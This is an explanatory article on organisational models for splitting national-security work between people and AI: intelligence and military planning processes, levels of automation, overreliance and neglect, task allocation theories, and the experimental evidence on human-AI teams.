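# Organisational models for balancing human and AI roles in national security decisions

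## What does it mean to balance human and machine work in national security?

Intelligence services find out what foreign governments and armed groups are doing, and military headquarters plan how to respond. Both have begun to hand parts of this work to artificial intelligence (AI). For each part, they must decide which steps the machine performs, how far it may go without a person's approval, and how people check the result. A *balance model* is a proposed set of answers to these questions. The term covers various proposals from officials, officers and academics, not a single theory.

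### From a question to a report

*How the IC Works*, the US intelligence community's public guide to itself, describes six steps for answering a question such as a president's about whether one country is about to attack its neighbour. Policymakers first say what they need to know (planning). Officers then meet human sources, satellites photograph bases and signals agencies intercept calls (collection), which produces raw intelligence that nobody has yet evaluated. Specialists decode, translate and sort this material (processing). Analysts weigh it, add context and write finished intelligence, an assessment of what is happening and what it means for the country (analysis). The assessment then goes to the people who will act on it (dissemination). Evaluation is formally the last step, but it goes on throughout, and the agencies collect more in response to readers' reactions and new questions.

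The best-known American product of this work is the President's Daily Brief. According to the official explainer *What is the PDB?*, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates and delivers it, with contributions from the CIA and other agencies. A former presidential briefer named Sanner, in an interview for The Cipher Brief's *Donald Trump and the President's Daily Brief*, compared it to a classified newspaper. She said that CIA analysts write most of it and that briefers carry it to a couple of dozen senior officials. The work doesn't always follow the six steps, since an impatient official may want a raw report before any analyst has worked on it.

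Intelligence agencies have adopted AI mainly for processing and analysis. The National Security Agency uses software to identify speakers and translate more than 90 languages, so that its analysts can find the relevant material in millions of intercepted communications. The CIA's OSIRIS platform uses large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to summarise large volumes of public material. Both examples come from The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*.

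In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, described AI "coworkers" that would draft key judgments (the main conclusions of an assessment), edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's professional standards and flag trends for analysts to review. He said they would not do the analysts' thinking. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), he also expected that within a decade officers would manage teams of *AI agents* (software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks with limited supervision).

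Ellis also disclosed that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) put this more strongly, describing the report as written with no human involvement. Neither description makes clear who chose the question, who picked the sources or whether anyone read the text before it went out, which anyone judging the arrangement would need to know.

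### From a mission to an order

The US Army's military decision-making process takes a staff from a mission to an order in seven steps. The chapters of the Center for Army Lessons Learned's official handbook, *Military Decisionmaking Process*, follow their sequence: the staff receives the mission, analyses it, develops several courses of action, examines each one and compares them. A *course of action* is a candidate plan that the staff prepares for a commander to choose from. If the mission is to seize a river crossing, one course of action might be to take the bridge at dawn and another to take a ford by night. The commander then chooses the best candidate, and the staff turns it into an operation plan or order, according to The Lightning Press' summary of the doctrine, *Military Decision Making Process*.

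Human staffs do this unevenly. The U.S. Army published its handbook *Military Decision-Making Process* to reverse bad trends that observers had seen in training exercises. The handbook stresses that the process needs an involved commander and a staff that has mastered it. A fair comparison between people and machines has to be based on how staffs actually perform.

Planning also prepares for choices during the operation. A decision point is a moment when the staff expects the commander will have to choose, and planners list possible responses in advance. They keep these in a decision support matrix, essentially a spreadsheet. For example, if the enemy's reserve passes a certain road junction, the commander considers sending in his own. The hard part is noticing, amid many reports and some deliberate deception, that the moment has come.

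Using AI to help commanders make decisions is an old idea. An essay in E-International Relations (2022) traces American interest in automated command aids to the 1960s. In the 1980s, the Pentagon's research agency set out to build AI that would process combat data and help commanders make sense of a battle. By 2022, the Pentagon's plans to link its forces' data, called Joint All-Domain Command and Control, included similar uses of AI to sort data and recommend courses of action. Such software is a *decision-support system*, which gives a person information, predictions or recommendations and leaves the decision to that person.

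### Tasks, authority and checks

A balance model specifies whether a person, a machine or both will do each step of a job (*task allocation*), whether the software may act or only make suggestions (*authority*), and how people check its work. An agency that announces "AI will translate the intercepts" has only allocated a task. Its staff still don't know whether a translation may go straight into a report, or how many translations a linguist must check.

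Authority comes in degrees. *Automation* (2003), in the design standard of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, defines automation as a device independently doing what a human used to do. The *level of automation* is how much of a given step the machine does without a person, from none to all, and researchers have built scales to measure it.

Two arrangements are common in this field. With a *human in the loop*, the machine cannot act until a person approves. With a *human on the loop*, the machine acts unless a supervising person stops it. They differ in what happens when the person does nothing. For example, software might warn military bases of incoming drones. If the duty officer has stepped away from the desk, no warning goes out when she is in the loop, but every warning goes out, including the false ones, when she is on the loop. Which arrangement is safer depends on whether a missed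 warning or a false one does more harm.

The proposals differ in how much they would change. In *AI and Expertise*, an article for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence itself as delegation. A policymaker cannot sit in on a foreign government's deliberations, so she delegates the work of observing and interpreting them to an intelligence service. This makes it easy to treat AI as one more link in a chain of delegation. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, proposes a more radical scheme, in which people and AI would collect, analyse and disseminate simultaneously, adjusting as they go. A manager could apply the delegation view to the six existing steps and ask who should do each. Under the second scheme the steps would merge, making it harder to tell where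 a task ends and a check on it begins.

### Why approval comes late

The essay in E-International Relations argues that decisions are "process outputs", so it is a mistake to focus on the moment of approval, as the phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" encourage people to do. It compares decisions to cooking, where using chilli powder instead of nutmeg changes the dinner before anyone eats it. Similarly, an AI system that works early in the process shapes the result, whoever approves it at the end.

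In a hypothetical case, software sorts 10,000 intercepts and passes 200 to an analyst, who reads them all carefully and writes a one-page assessment. Staff feed the assessment into a planning tool, which offers three courses of action, and the commander picks one. People were in the loop by the usual definition, because they approved both the assessment and the plan. Yet nobody read the other 9,800 intercepts, and the commander could not choose a plan that the tool didn't offer.

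Commanders have always depended on other people to filter information for them, which limits the argument. But software can apply the same flaw to every item it processes, whereas human analysts would make different mistakes from one another. An opaque system also gives the people who rely on its output little to question.

The form of the output matters too. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), also in the CIA's journal, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight, and that the models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses. The paper argues that this could happen but gives no figures for how often it does. If it is right, an analyst may have half made up her mind before she formally reviews a draft.

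### Relying too much and too little

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats trust as a state of mind and reliance as behaviour, and either can occur without the other. For example, an officer with ten minutes left to decide may distrust a program and use its answer anyway.

The standard terms for bad reliance on automation come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley, who called overreliance *misuse* and neglect or underuse *disuse*. Overreliance means accepting machine output that is wrong, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Neglect means rejecting machine output that is right, or not using a tool that would improve the work.

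Overreliance therefore takes two forms. An analyst makes an error of commission when she acts on a wrong output, for instance by copying a mistranslated sentence into her report. She makes an error of omission when the software fails to flag an important intercept and she doesn't look because she assumes there is nothing to find. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* made an error of omission when their automated navigation system malfunctioned and nobody stepped in, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Both kinds of error often stem from *automation bias*, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own checking.

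Parasuraman and Riley blamed neglect mostly on false alarms, which multiply when designers forget how rare their target is. If one vehicle in 1,000 on a road is a missile launcher, a detector that catches every launcher but also goes off for 2 per cent of other vehicles will raise about 20 false alarms for each launcher. A crew that learns to ignore such a detector is behaving understandably, but will sooner or later ignore a true alarm. Another cause of neglect is *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to prefer human judgment to an algorithm's even when the algorithm is more accurate.

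It is often hard to tell whether managers who restrict AI are being prudent or neglectful. In 2024, managers of American and Australian intelligence analysts were banning generative AI or severely limiting its use. *AI The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a report by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, called the worries about technical limits and missing legal guidance well-founded at the time. A ban was prudent if the tools of 2024 would have made the analysis worse and neglectful if they would have made it better, but only a test of the tools on the actual work could have shown which.

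Parasuraman and Riley also used the term *abuse* for cases where designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on the people who remain, who are left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. Abuse in this sense encourages both misuse and disuse, so when an operator relies on automation too much or too little, the cause may be that someone else allocated the tasks poorly.

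### Two analysts with the same acceptance rate

For a single piece of advice there are four possibilities:

| | The person accepts it | The person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Calibrated reliance | Neglect |
| **The advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Calibrated reliance |

*Calibrated reliance* means accepting machine output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An error of omission fits the table only if a lack of output from the machine counts as advice that nothing needs attention.

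Organisations can easily count how often their staff accept an AI's output. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found that eight reported how often people agreed with the AI. They point out that this figure does not show whether the reliance was appropriate. For example, a tool might answer 100 yes-or-no questions and get 90 right, and two analysts might each accept 90 of its answers. One analyst could have rejected the 10 wrong answers, while the other rejected 10 correct ones and accepted every error.

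| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First analyst | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Second analyst | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

Both analysts accept 90 per cent of the tool's answers. The first catches every error and ends with 100 correct answers. The second accepts nine of the ten wrong answers and rejects nine right ones, which leaves her with 82 correct answers, fewer than the 90 the tool would have reached unchecked. Because she accepts nine in ten answers whether they are right or wrong, her approval gives no indication of whether an answer is correct. A supervisor who saw only her 10 per cent rejection rate might well think she was a careful reviewer.

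Even the full table doesn't show whether the tool changed an analyst's answer, because an analyst who accepts a right answer may have already reached it herself. Many of the experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis therefore have people write down their own answer first, then show them the AI's and let them revise. The researchers can then count how often people give up a wrong answer for the AI's right one, and how often they keep a right answer when the AI's is wrong. An intelligence service could do the same, though its analysts would have to do the work twice. However, 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people, so they are better evidence for the method than for how trained officers would behave.

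This counting requires knowing which answers were right. A second linguist can check a translation within an hour, but it may take years to learn whether a forecast that a government will fall was correct. An assessment written by a language model can also be right in one paragraph and wrong in the next. So for much of the work that matters most to decision-makers, a service may not be able to tell which of the two analysts it employs.

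## Which tasks should go to people and which to machines?

The best-known early answer comes from research on air traffic control. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report that compared people with the machines of the day. He and his colleagues thought people were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgment. They thought machines were better at responding fast, applying force smoothly, repeating routine work, calculating, and doing many things at once. Fitts's list suggests giving each task to whichever does it better.

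Parts of the list are out of date. Fitts assigned pattern recognition to people, but software such as the National Security Agency's speaker identification now does some of it. An agency could fix that by revising the list every year. It would be harder to answer the main objection to the method, which is that handing one task to a machine changes the tasks that remain.

### What happens to the remaining work

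The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate the steps they understand and leave the operator with the rest, plus the job of watching the machine and taking over when it fails. The operator then gets little practice for the hardest moments. If software translates the routine intercepts and a linguist handles only the difficult ones, she no longer hears the ordinary conversations that would help her notice an odd one. After a few years, the service may have nobody who could take the routine work back.

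Her skill at checking the software can also change. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* argues that people compensate best for an imperfect system when it errs often enough to keep them alert. If so, a more accurate translation program could make the linguist a worse checker, and a list of what people and machines do well in isolation would not show this.

Giving tasks to machines also changes whole organisations. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, calls it a myth that machines simply substitute for people. Computers replaced some human calculation, but they also created work for people who design applications, repair faults and train technicians. An army that buys planning software so that it can employ fewer staff officers may need other people to maintain the software and its data.

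### Sharing a task instead of dividing it

Matthew Johnson and other robotics researchers proposed a different starting point in *Coactive Design* (2014). For each step of a job, the designer asks who could do it alone, who could help, and what each would need from the other. The aim is to support *interdependence*, where people and machines rely on each other within tasks as well as between them. Johnson and his colleagues have called this "combine and succeed", in contrast to divide and conquer.

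For example, an intelligence unit might want to find mobile missile launchers in satellite images:

| Step | Who could do it alone | How the other could help |
|---|---|---|
| Search the images for vehicles | Software, with some misses | The analyst marks places where launchers have hidden before |
| Tell a launcher from a decoy | The analyst, slowly | Software finds earlier images of the same site |
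| Decide whether to report it | The analyst | Software shows how often similar finds proved false |

A designer using Fitts's list would probably give the search to the software and the other two steps to the analyst. Under the interdependence approach, the unit can switch between arrangements. On a quiet day the analyst might search the images herself and use the software to check for anything she missed. In a crisis the software might search everything and send her only the doubtful cases.

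To share work this flexibly, the analyst must be able to see what the software is doing, predict roughly what it will do next and redirect it. If a program returns ten images without showing which areas it searched, she can't tell where to look for herself. Flexible sharing also takes more design work and more of the analyst's time, and it can blur responsibility for a missed launcher if either she or the software could have found it. Nor does it explain why software would be good at one step and bad at another, which organisations need to predict when allocating tasks nobody has yet automated.

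### Prediction and judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, offer such an explanation. They divide a decision into four parts:

- **Data** is information about the world, such as a radar track.
- **Prediction** is filling in missing information from the available data. It includes classifying and translating as well as forecasting, so identifying the radar track as a drone is a prediction.
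- **Judgment** is specifying payoffs, which means deciding how good or bad each possible outcome would be.
- **Action** is carrying out the choice.

Military writers know a similar cycle as the OODA loop: observe, orient, decide, act.

The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* uses the example of an umbrella to distinguish prediction from judgment. An AI can predict rain, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth the hassle of carrying an umbrella. In decision theory, a decision-maker picks the action *a* with the highest value of Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*). Prediction supplies *p*(*s*), the probability of each situation *s*, and judgment supplies *u*(*a*, *s*), how good the action would be in that situation.

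Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that data and human judgment become more valuable because machine learning has made prediction cheaper. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more of it and also want more butter, because the two are *complements*, goods that are worth more together. Similarly, organisations will make more predictions as the cost falls, and each one needs data to produce it and a person to decide what is at stake. Their later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), concludes that relying more on AI will make people more important in war.

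They cite earlier waves of automation as support. Industrial machinery automated much of the action in war, and digital sensors and networks automated much of the data collection. Each change shifted people to other tasks. For instance, guided weapons let armies use smaller forces, but deciding what those forces should hit required more complex command arrangements.

A machine can run without people if they can specify in advance what it should do in each case, because a single act of judgment can then cover thousands of decisions. This gives senior commanders more control. When the right choice depends on local details, someone has to judge each case, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect junior soldiers to do much of this work. A corporal would have to assess whether the data behind a prediction were reliable and whether acting on it served a political purpose.

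The argument that judgment becomes more valuable as machines make prediction easier is weaker than it looks. It relies on the theory in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019), in which prediction and judgment are complements only as long as judgment is not too difficult. A better forecast is of little use to a staff who cannot work out what they would want in each case. Goldfarb and Lindsay themselves stress how difficult judgment is in war, so more predictions might leave a headquarters with more warnings than it can assess.

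### The four cells

The usefulness of AI for a given task, on this account, depends on how good the data are and how clear the judgment is. Goldfarb and Lindsay cross the two to get four cells, each with an example:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgment** | *Automation advantage*: logistics and administration | *Automation risk*: targeting error |
| **Difficult judgment** | *Human-machine teaming*: intelligence and planning | *Human advantage*: strategy and command |

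*Automation advantage* covers work that a peacetime bureaucracy has standardised, such as reordering spare parts. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect many such tasks to be fully automated.

*Automation risk* arises when a machine has a clear goal but too little reliable data to pursue it safely. An autonomous weapon ordered to destroy enemy vehicles might fire on civilians or friendly troops because it has too few examples to distinguish them from the enemy. Lindsay describes an earlier case, the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American research programme of the 1980s with the clear goal of shooting down ballistic missiles automatically. David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from the programme's computing panel, argued that the designers could not know the characteristics of enemy missiles and decoys before the battle or test the software under realistic conditions. The programme's supporters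 wanted automation because the system would have to decide quickly. The grid has no axis for time, so it can be used to identify the danger in such a system but not to determine what to do when people are too slow.

In *human-machine teaming*, software helps people handle large amounts of information, but people have to guide and audit the software. For example, a unit hunting for artillery might use software to sort drone video. If the unit's mission changes to protecting a relief convoy, the software may keep flagging artillery when the unit now needs to find roadblocks, and a person has to notice the mismatch.

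*Human advantage* covers choices such as whether to accept a ceasefire, where there are few comparable cases to learn from and people on the same side disagree about what they want. The advantage is relative to machines, and people can still judge badly. The National Interest notes that almost everyone overestimated Russia and underestimated Ukraine in the war in Ukraine, even with the best data and assessments available.

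### A parts order and an invasion warning

Ordering fuel filters for a peacetime brigade's trucks belongs in the automation advantage cell. The brigade has years of records of filter use, and software can predict next month's demand from them. A logistics officer still has to judge how bad it is to run out. If she decides that being one filter short is 19 times as bad as having one left over, the best stock level is the one that covers demand with a probability of 19 ÷ (19 + 1), or 95 per cent. She sets the 19-to-1 ratio once, and the software can then place every order.

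War disrupts both halves of this arrangement. Dust wears out filters faster than the records suggest, and the enemy may hit a depot. If two battalions need the last hundred filters, the choice depends on whose mission matters more, which can't be determined from a stock ratio. The task has moved towards the human advantage cell, so the brigade needs a way for the software to stop and hand the decision back to a person. The National Interest similarly argues that just-in-time resupply could not have made up for Russia's failure to plan for determined resistance when it invaded Ukraine. Lindsay concludes that even routine military tasks will be hard to automate completely, because staff work constantly requires judgment.

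Assessing whether one country is about to invade its neighbour is hard to place on the grid as a single task, because its parts differ. Counting tanks near the border may have plentiful data and a clear standard of success, though analysts must watch for decoys. There is little data for estimating what the country's leader intends, since he has started few wars, and he may be bluffing. Software can do much of the counting and help analysts search the intercepts for signs of intent, while the analysts estimate the intent themselves.

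Deciding when to warn requires a judgement about the stakes as well as an estimate of probability. Let *p* be the probability of an attack, and suppose missing an attack would be *k* times as bad as a false alarm. The expected harm from staying silent exceeds that from warning when *p* is greater than 1 ÷ (1 + *k*). The agency should therefore warn above 10 per cent if *k* is 9, but only above 25 per cent if *k* is 3. An estimate of 15 per cent would justify a warning in the first case but not the second, and a more accurate model would not resolve a disagreement about *k*. Command decisions similarly require someone to balance political and military factors, according to War on the Rocks.

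The example also shows that "judgment" has two meanings. Intelligence services may call a statement that an attack is likely a "key judgment", but in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense it is a prediction, because it fills in missing information. Their claim that judgment stays human therefore covers less of analysts' work than it seems to. Analysts keep the estimate of intent mainly because the data are poor. If better data or better models change that, the case for leaving this work to people will weaken, though the policymaker will still choose *k*.

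### Can software that drafts plans exercise judgment?

Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote their 2020 paper before staff officers could ask a chatbot for a plan. A language model can now propose three courses of action, rank them and generate a rationale, and Lindsay defines judgment partly as ranking preferences over outcomes. The US military has used the language model Claude with Palantir's Maven system to rank targets by priority in Iran and Venezuela, according to Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026).

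Lindsay replies that generative AI still works by statistical prediction, filling in missing text much as other systems predict a missing label or tomorrow's weather. On this view, a model that ranks a dawn attack above a night crossing is predicting how a competent planner would rank them and has no preference of its own. A commander still has to decide how many casualties the bridge is worth, and she can face an investigation or a court martial for that decision.

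This is a good account of where values come from and who should answer for them, but it is less convincing about what happens in practice. A planning tool that compares a fast attack with many casualties to a slower, safer one must weigh speed against casualties, even if no officer chose the weight. If the commander just accepts the top plan, the tool's ranking replaces her own. The tool's output can therefore be a prediction in Lindsay's technical sense and still decide a question of value.

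A headquarters can't leave judgment to people merely by assigning "prediction" to the software and "judgment" to the staff. It also has to check the software's draft for assumptions about how much each outcome is worth. One way is to ask for the ranking again with casualties weighted twice as heavily. If the order of the plans changes, the choice depends on the weight given to casualties, which an officer should set. If not, the staff can spend their time on the facts.

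Whether machines could ever take over judgment itself is a separate question. A Georgia Tech release (2022) about Goldfarb and Lindsay's study left open whether some components of judgment cannot be automated. Lindsay held in 2026 that success or failure in war still usually depends on the people who use the machines. The Conversation's *US military leans into AI for attack on Iran* supports this by citing the decades of investment, the infrastructure and the skilled personnel behind the military's use of AI. That is evidence that AI needs many people around it, but it doesn't establish that those people make the important choices.

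### Do people and AI do better together?

Most models for balancing human and AI roles assume that a person working with AI will outperform either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* with a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments. They searched 5,126 papers and found 74 that reported how well people, AI and the two together performed. These papers, from January 2020 to June 2023, contained 106 experiments and 370 results.

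Their measure, Hedges' *g*, is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. On a test where people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means a loss of about 2.3 points. Vaccaro and colleagues compared the combination with whichever of the two did better alone:

| Experiments | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
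| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content, such as text or images | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person better than AI alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than person alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, though they did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). An agency that compared its analysts only with their own past performance could therefore judge the AI a success without noticing that the software did better by itself.

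The gain for creative tasks is uncertain because the estimate is based on 34 results and its interval includes zero, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant. Results varied greatly between experiments, so the overall average is a poor guide to any particular job.

Whether combining people and AI helped depended most on which was better alone. One group of researchers in the sample ran the same experiment on several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, four points below the AI alone. People classifying birds scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues offer a hypothesis that fits this pattern: people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine.

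In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. This is close to the human-in-the-loop arrangement that many organisations adopt as a safeguard. The results give no reason to expect an approver to improve accuracy when the software is better than the approver.

These results bear less directly on the lower half of Goldfarb and Lindsay's grid. Scoring a choice between fixed options generally requires knowing which option was right, so most of these tasks had something close to a defined judgment. The losses where AI alone was better therefore fit the automation advantage cell, where Goldfarb and Lindsay would expect a machine to manage without help. Strategy and crisis warning rarely have a known right answer, so an average drawn from tasks involving hotel reviews and bird photographs is weak evidence about them.

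Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person who lowers average performance may still be worth including if she prevents rare but very serious errors. Suppose software identifies military vehicles correctly 95 per cent of the time, and a reviewer brings that down to 93 per cent but catches nearly every case in which it has mistaken an ambulance for a target. Most commanders would want to keep her, but they would need to measure those particular errors to know she was catching them.

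Dividing the work between a person and a machine may do better than having each make the whole decision. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate subtasks in advance. The average effect was positive, at 0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to +0.87, so the true effect could easily be negative. The interdependence approach and Fitts's list both depend on some division of this kind being effective, and these experiments can't show whether either approach works.

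Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, build on the meta-analysis by allocating tasks according to their complexity and the harm an error could do. They would let AI work alone on simple, low-risk tasks and collaborate with people on complex, low-risk ones. They want close human oversight of simple but dangerous tasks. This corrects an omission in Goldfarb and Lindsay's grid, which favours automation when the data are good and the goal is clear, however much harm a mistake could do. They would have people lead on tasks that are both complex and dangerous, while the AI criticises their reasoning. In the invasion example, analysts would write the assessment and the software would look for evidence against it.

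In proposing their scheme, Afroogh and colleagues argue that people should never work entirely without AI, because that would neglect a useful resource. But they also cite an analysis of medical care by Dai and Singh (2023), in which AI worked best as a first filter for low-risk patients and as a second opinion for high-risk ones. For some patients in between, where uncertainty was greatest, the best choice was to use no AI. An agency should therefore test people alone, the software alone, and the two together, using its own tasks and staff.

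## How is the degree of automation set?

An organisation that uses software for a task has to decide how much the software may do before a person steps in. The best-known scale for this comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of how people could remotely control vehicles that searched for and recovered objects underwater. An operator could steer every movement of a mechanical arm, give the computer a goal and let it do the rest, or use one of many arrangements in between.

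### Ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank sorted these arrangements into ten levels. Researchers usually cite the later wording in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, which runs roughly as follows:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
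| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no reference to the person |

Up to level 4, the software only advises. Level 5 corresponds to a human in the loop and level 6 to a human on the loop. From level 7 upwards, the human learns of a decision only after the software has carried it out, if at all.

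The scale doesn't specify how long the veto period lasts. Level 6 includes an officer who has an hour to stop a strike, which is enough time to examine the evidence, as well as one who has ten seconds and can hardly examine it at all.

Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of the research, reports a long dispute about such scales. Critics say that they lack a scientific basis, fix the division of work in advance and treat people and machines as interchangeable. Defenders reply that the levels can change during the work and that they give vague words such as "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning. The defenders are right that a common vocabulary helps, since two officers may agree on a "semi-autonomous" system when one has level 3 in mind and the other level 7. But a single number can't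 describe a system that does several things, because each may be automated to a different degree.

### A level for each stage

The 2000 model deals with this problem by dividing a task into four stages and setting a level for each:

- **Gathering information** includes pointing sensors and filtering what they collect.
- **Analysing it** means combining the information into an assessment or a forecast.
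- **Choosing** means selecting what to do.
- **Acting** means carrying out the choice.

The ten levels mainly describe choosing and acting, so the earlier stages need their own scales. When software gathers information, a low level might mean moving a camera, a middle level sorting the pictures by importance, and a high level hiding those it classifies as irrelevant. A system can be highly automated at one stage and barely automated at the next, as when software filters intercepts and a commander approves a plan.

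Parasuraman and colleagues also proposed a procedure for choosing the levels. Designers pick a provisional level for each stage and assess how it would affect the people involved. The primary criteria are mental workload, situation awareness (knowing what is going on and what is likely to happen next), complacency, and loss of skill. If a level does badly on these, the designers change it. They then apply secondary criteria, chiefly how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision would do, and change the level again if necessary.

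The order of the criteria helps prevent the problem Bainbridge described, because designers who considered reliability first would tend to automate whatever the software did well and leave the rest to people.

The FAA's design standard is stricter than the approach of Parasuraman and colleagues, which lets designers weigh a loss of awareness against the gain from automation. The standard permits automating a function only if this improves system performance without reducing human involvement, situation awareness or human performance of the task. If automation usually reduces people's awareness somewhat, the standard would rule out a good deal of useful software.

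### A targeting task

In a hypothetical case, an enemy howitzer is shelling a town and moves about ten minutes after each salvo. A brigade headquarters has a radar that tracks shells, a dozen drones and three officers to direct return fire. The brigade wants to know how much of this work to give to software.

For gathering information, the designers first propose that the software show the officers only clips in which it detects a military vehicle. This reduces workload, since three people can't watch twelve videos. But it lowers their situation awareness, because they won't see a column of refugees on the road beside the gun. The designers therefore have the software sort the clips, keep those without a detected vehicle available, and always show a wide view of the target area on screen.

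For analysis, the proposed system would show a single figure, such as "howitzer, 92 per cent". An officer who sees only the figure cannot check it and may stop trying to. The revised version shows the radar track and video behind the figure, along with any evidence against it. The designers then consider reliability and find that nobody has tested the software against decoys, so they require a second sensor to confirm each detection.

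For choosing, the designers settle on level 3, where the software offers a few options, including waiting. They considered level 6 because time is short. At that level, the software would select a gun and fire unless someone objected. They chose the lower level because an officer who rarely needed to object would probably become complacent, and a mistaken strike on a house can't be undone.

Acting on a decision, by contrast, can be automated with little loss to anyone's understanding. Once an officer has chosen, software can turn the target's position into firing instructions for the gun, which reduces the risk of mistakes from typing coordinates by hand under pressure.

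| Stage | First proposal | Setting after the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Show only flagged clips | Sort the clips and keep the wide view |
| Analysing | Give one confidence figure | Show the evidence and require a second sensor |
| Choosing | Level 6 | Level 3 |
| Acting | Send instructions automatically | The same, after an officer's choice |

Suppose that going from level 6 to level 3 adds two minutes. The brigade can still strike in time if the howitzer stays for ten minutes, but not if it leaves after 90 seconds. In that case the commander must either let some guns escape or accept more mistaken strikes. The procedure makes this choice visible but doesn't determine how much delay a gain in awareness justifies, so two competent teams could choose different settings. A legal rule may also rule out some settings.

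The result resembles the advice in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (2007), which applies the model to military command. The paper recommends a high level of automation for gathering and analysing information, and a moderate level for decisions unless the automation is completely reliable. No targeting software will be completely reliable, so following this advice means keeping people involved in those decisions.

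### Does more automation make failures worse?

The advice assumes that automating the choice is riskier than automating the analysis. The main evidence for this is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, which covered 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. An arrangement counted as more automated if the machine did more within a stage or took over later stages.

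Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's τ, which measures how closely two rankings agree. It is +1 if every increase in automation goes with an increase in the measured outcome, −1 if every increase goes with a decrease, and about zero if there is no consistent relationship.

| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average τ with more automation |
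|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by operators | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was associated with better results in normal operation and worse results when the automation failed. Researchers call this the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder. Onnasch and colleagues found no safe middle level of automation, since each increase seemed to add some risk.

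The fall in workload narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and two of the 12 experiments pointed strongly towards an increase. *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload, visual behavior, and engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), which pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants, also found no significant differences in mental workload. An agency that buys software to relieve tired analysts should therefore measure whether their workload falls.

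Onnasch and colleagues then looked at the six experiments in which automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. The correlation between the degree of automation and ordinary performance rose to +0.68, while the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. They suggested that people who choose actions themselves keep a better grasp of the situation, which helps them when the machine fails.

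The −0.90 is much weaker evidence than it looks. Judging by the individual results listed, only two of the six experiments measured how well people took over after a breakdown, so the figure is an average of two results. Both experiments measured complete breakdowns, where the operator knows that the machine has stopped, but targeting software can fail by continuing to run and recommending the wrong house.

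An experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) comes closer to that case. Eighteen participants played a simulated command-and-control task in which they picked the most dangerous enemy unit and chose a friendly unit to attack it. One kind of software supplied only information, such as the distances between units. Three others helped with the choice: one listed the possible pairings, one gave the best three, and one gave only the best. The software was right either 80 or 60 per cent of the time.

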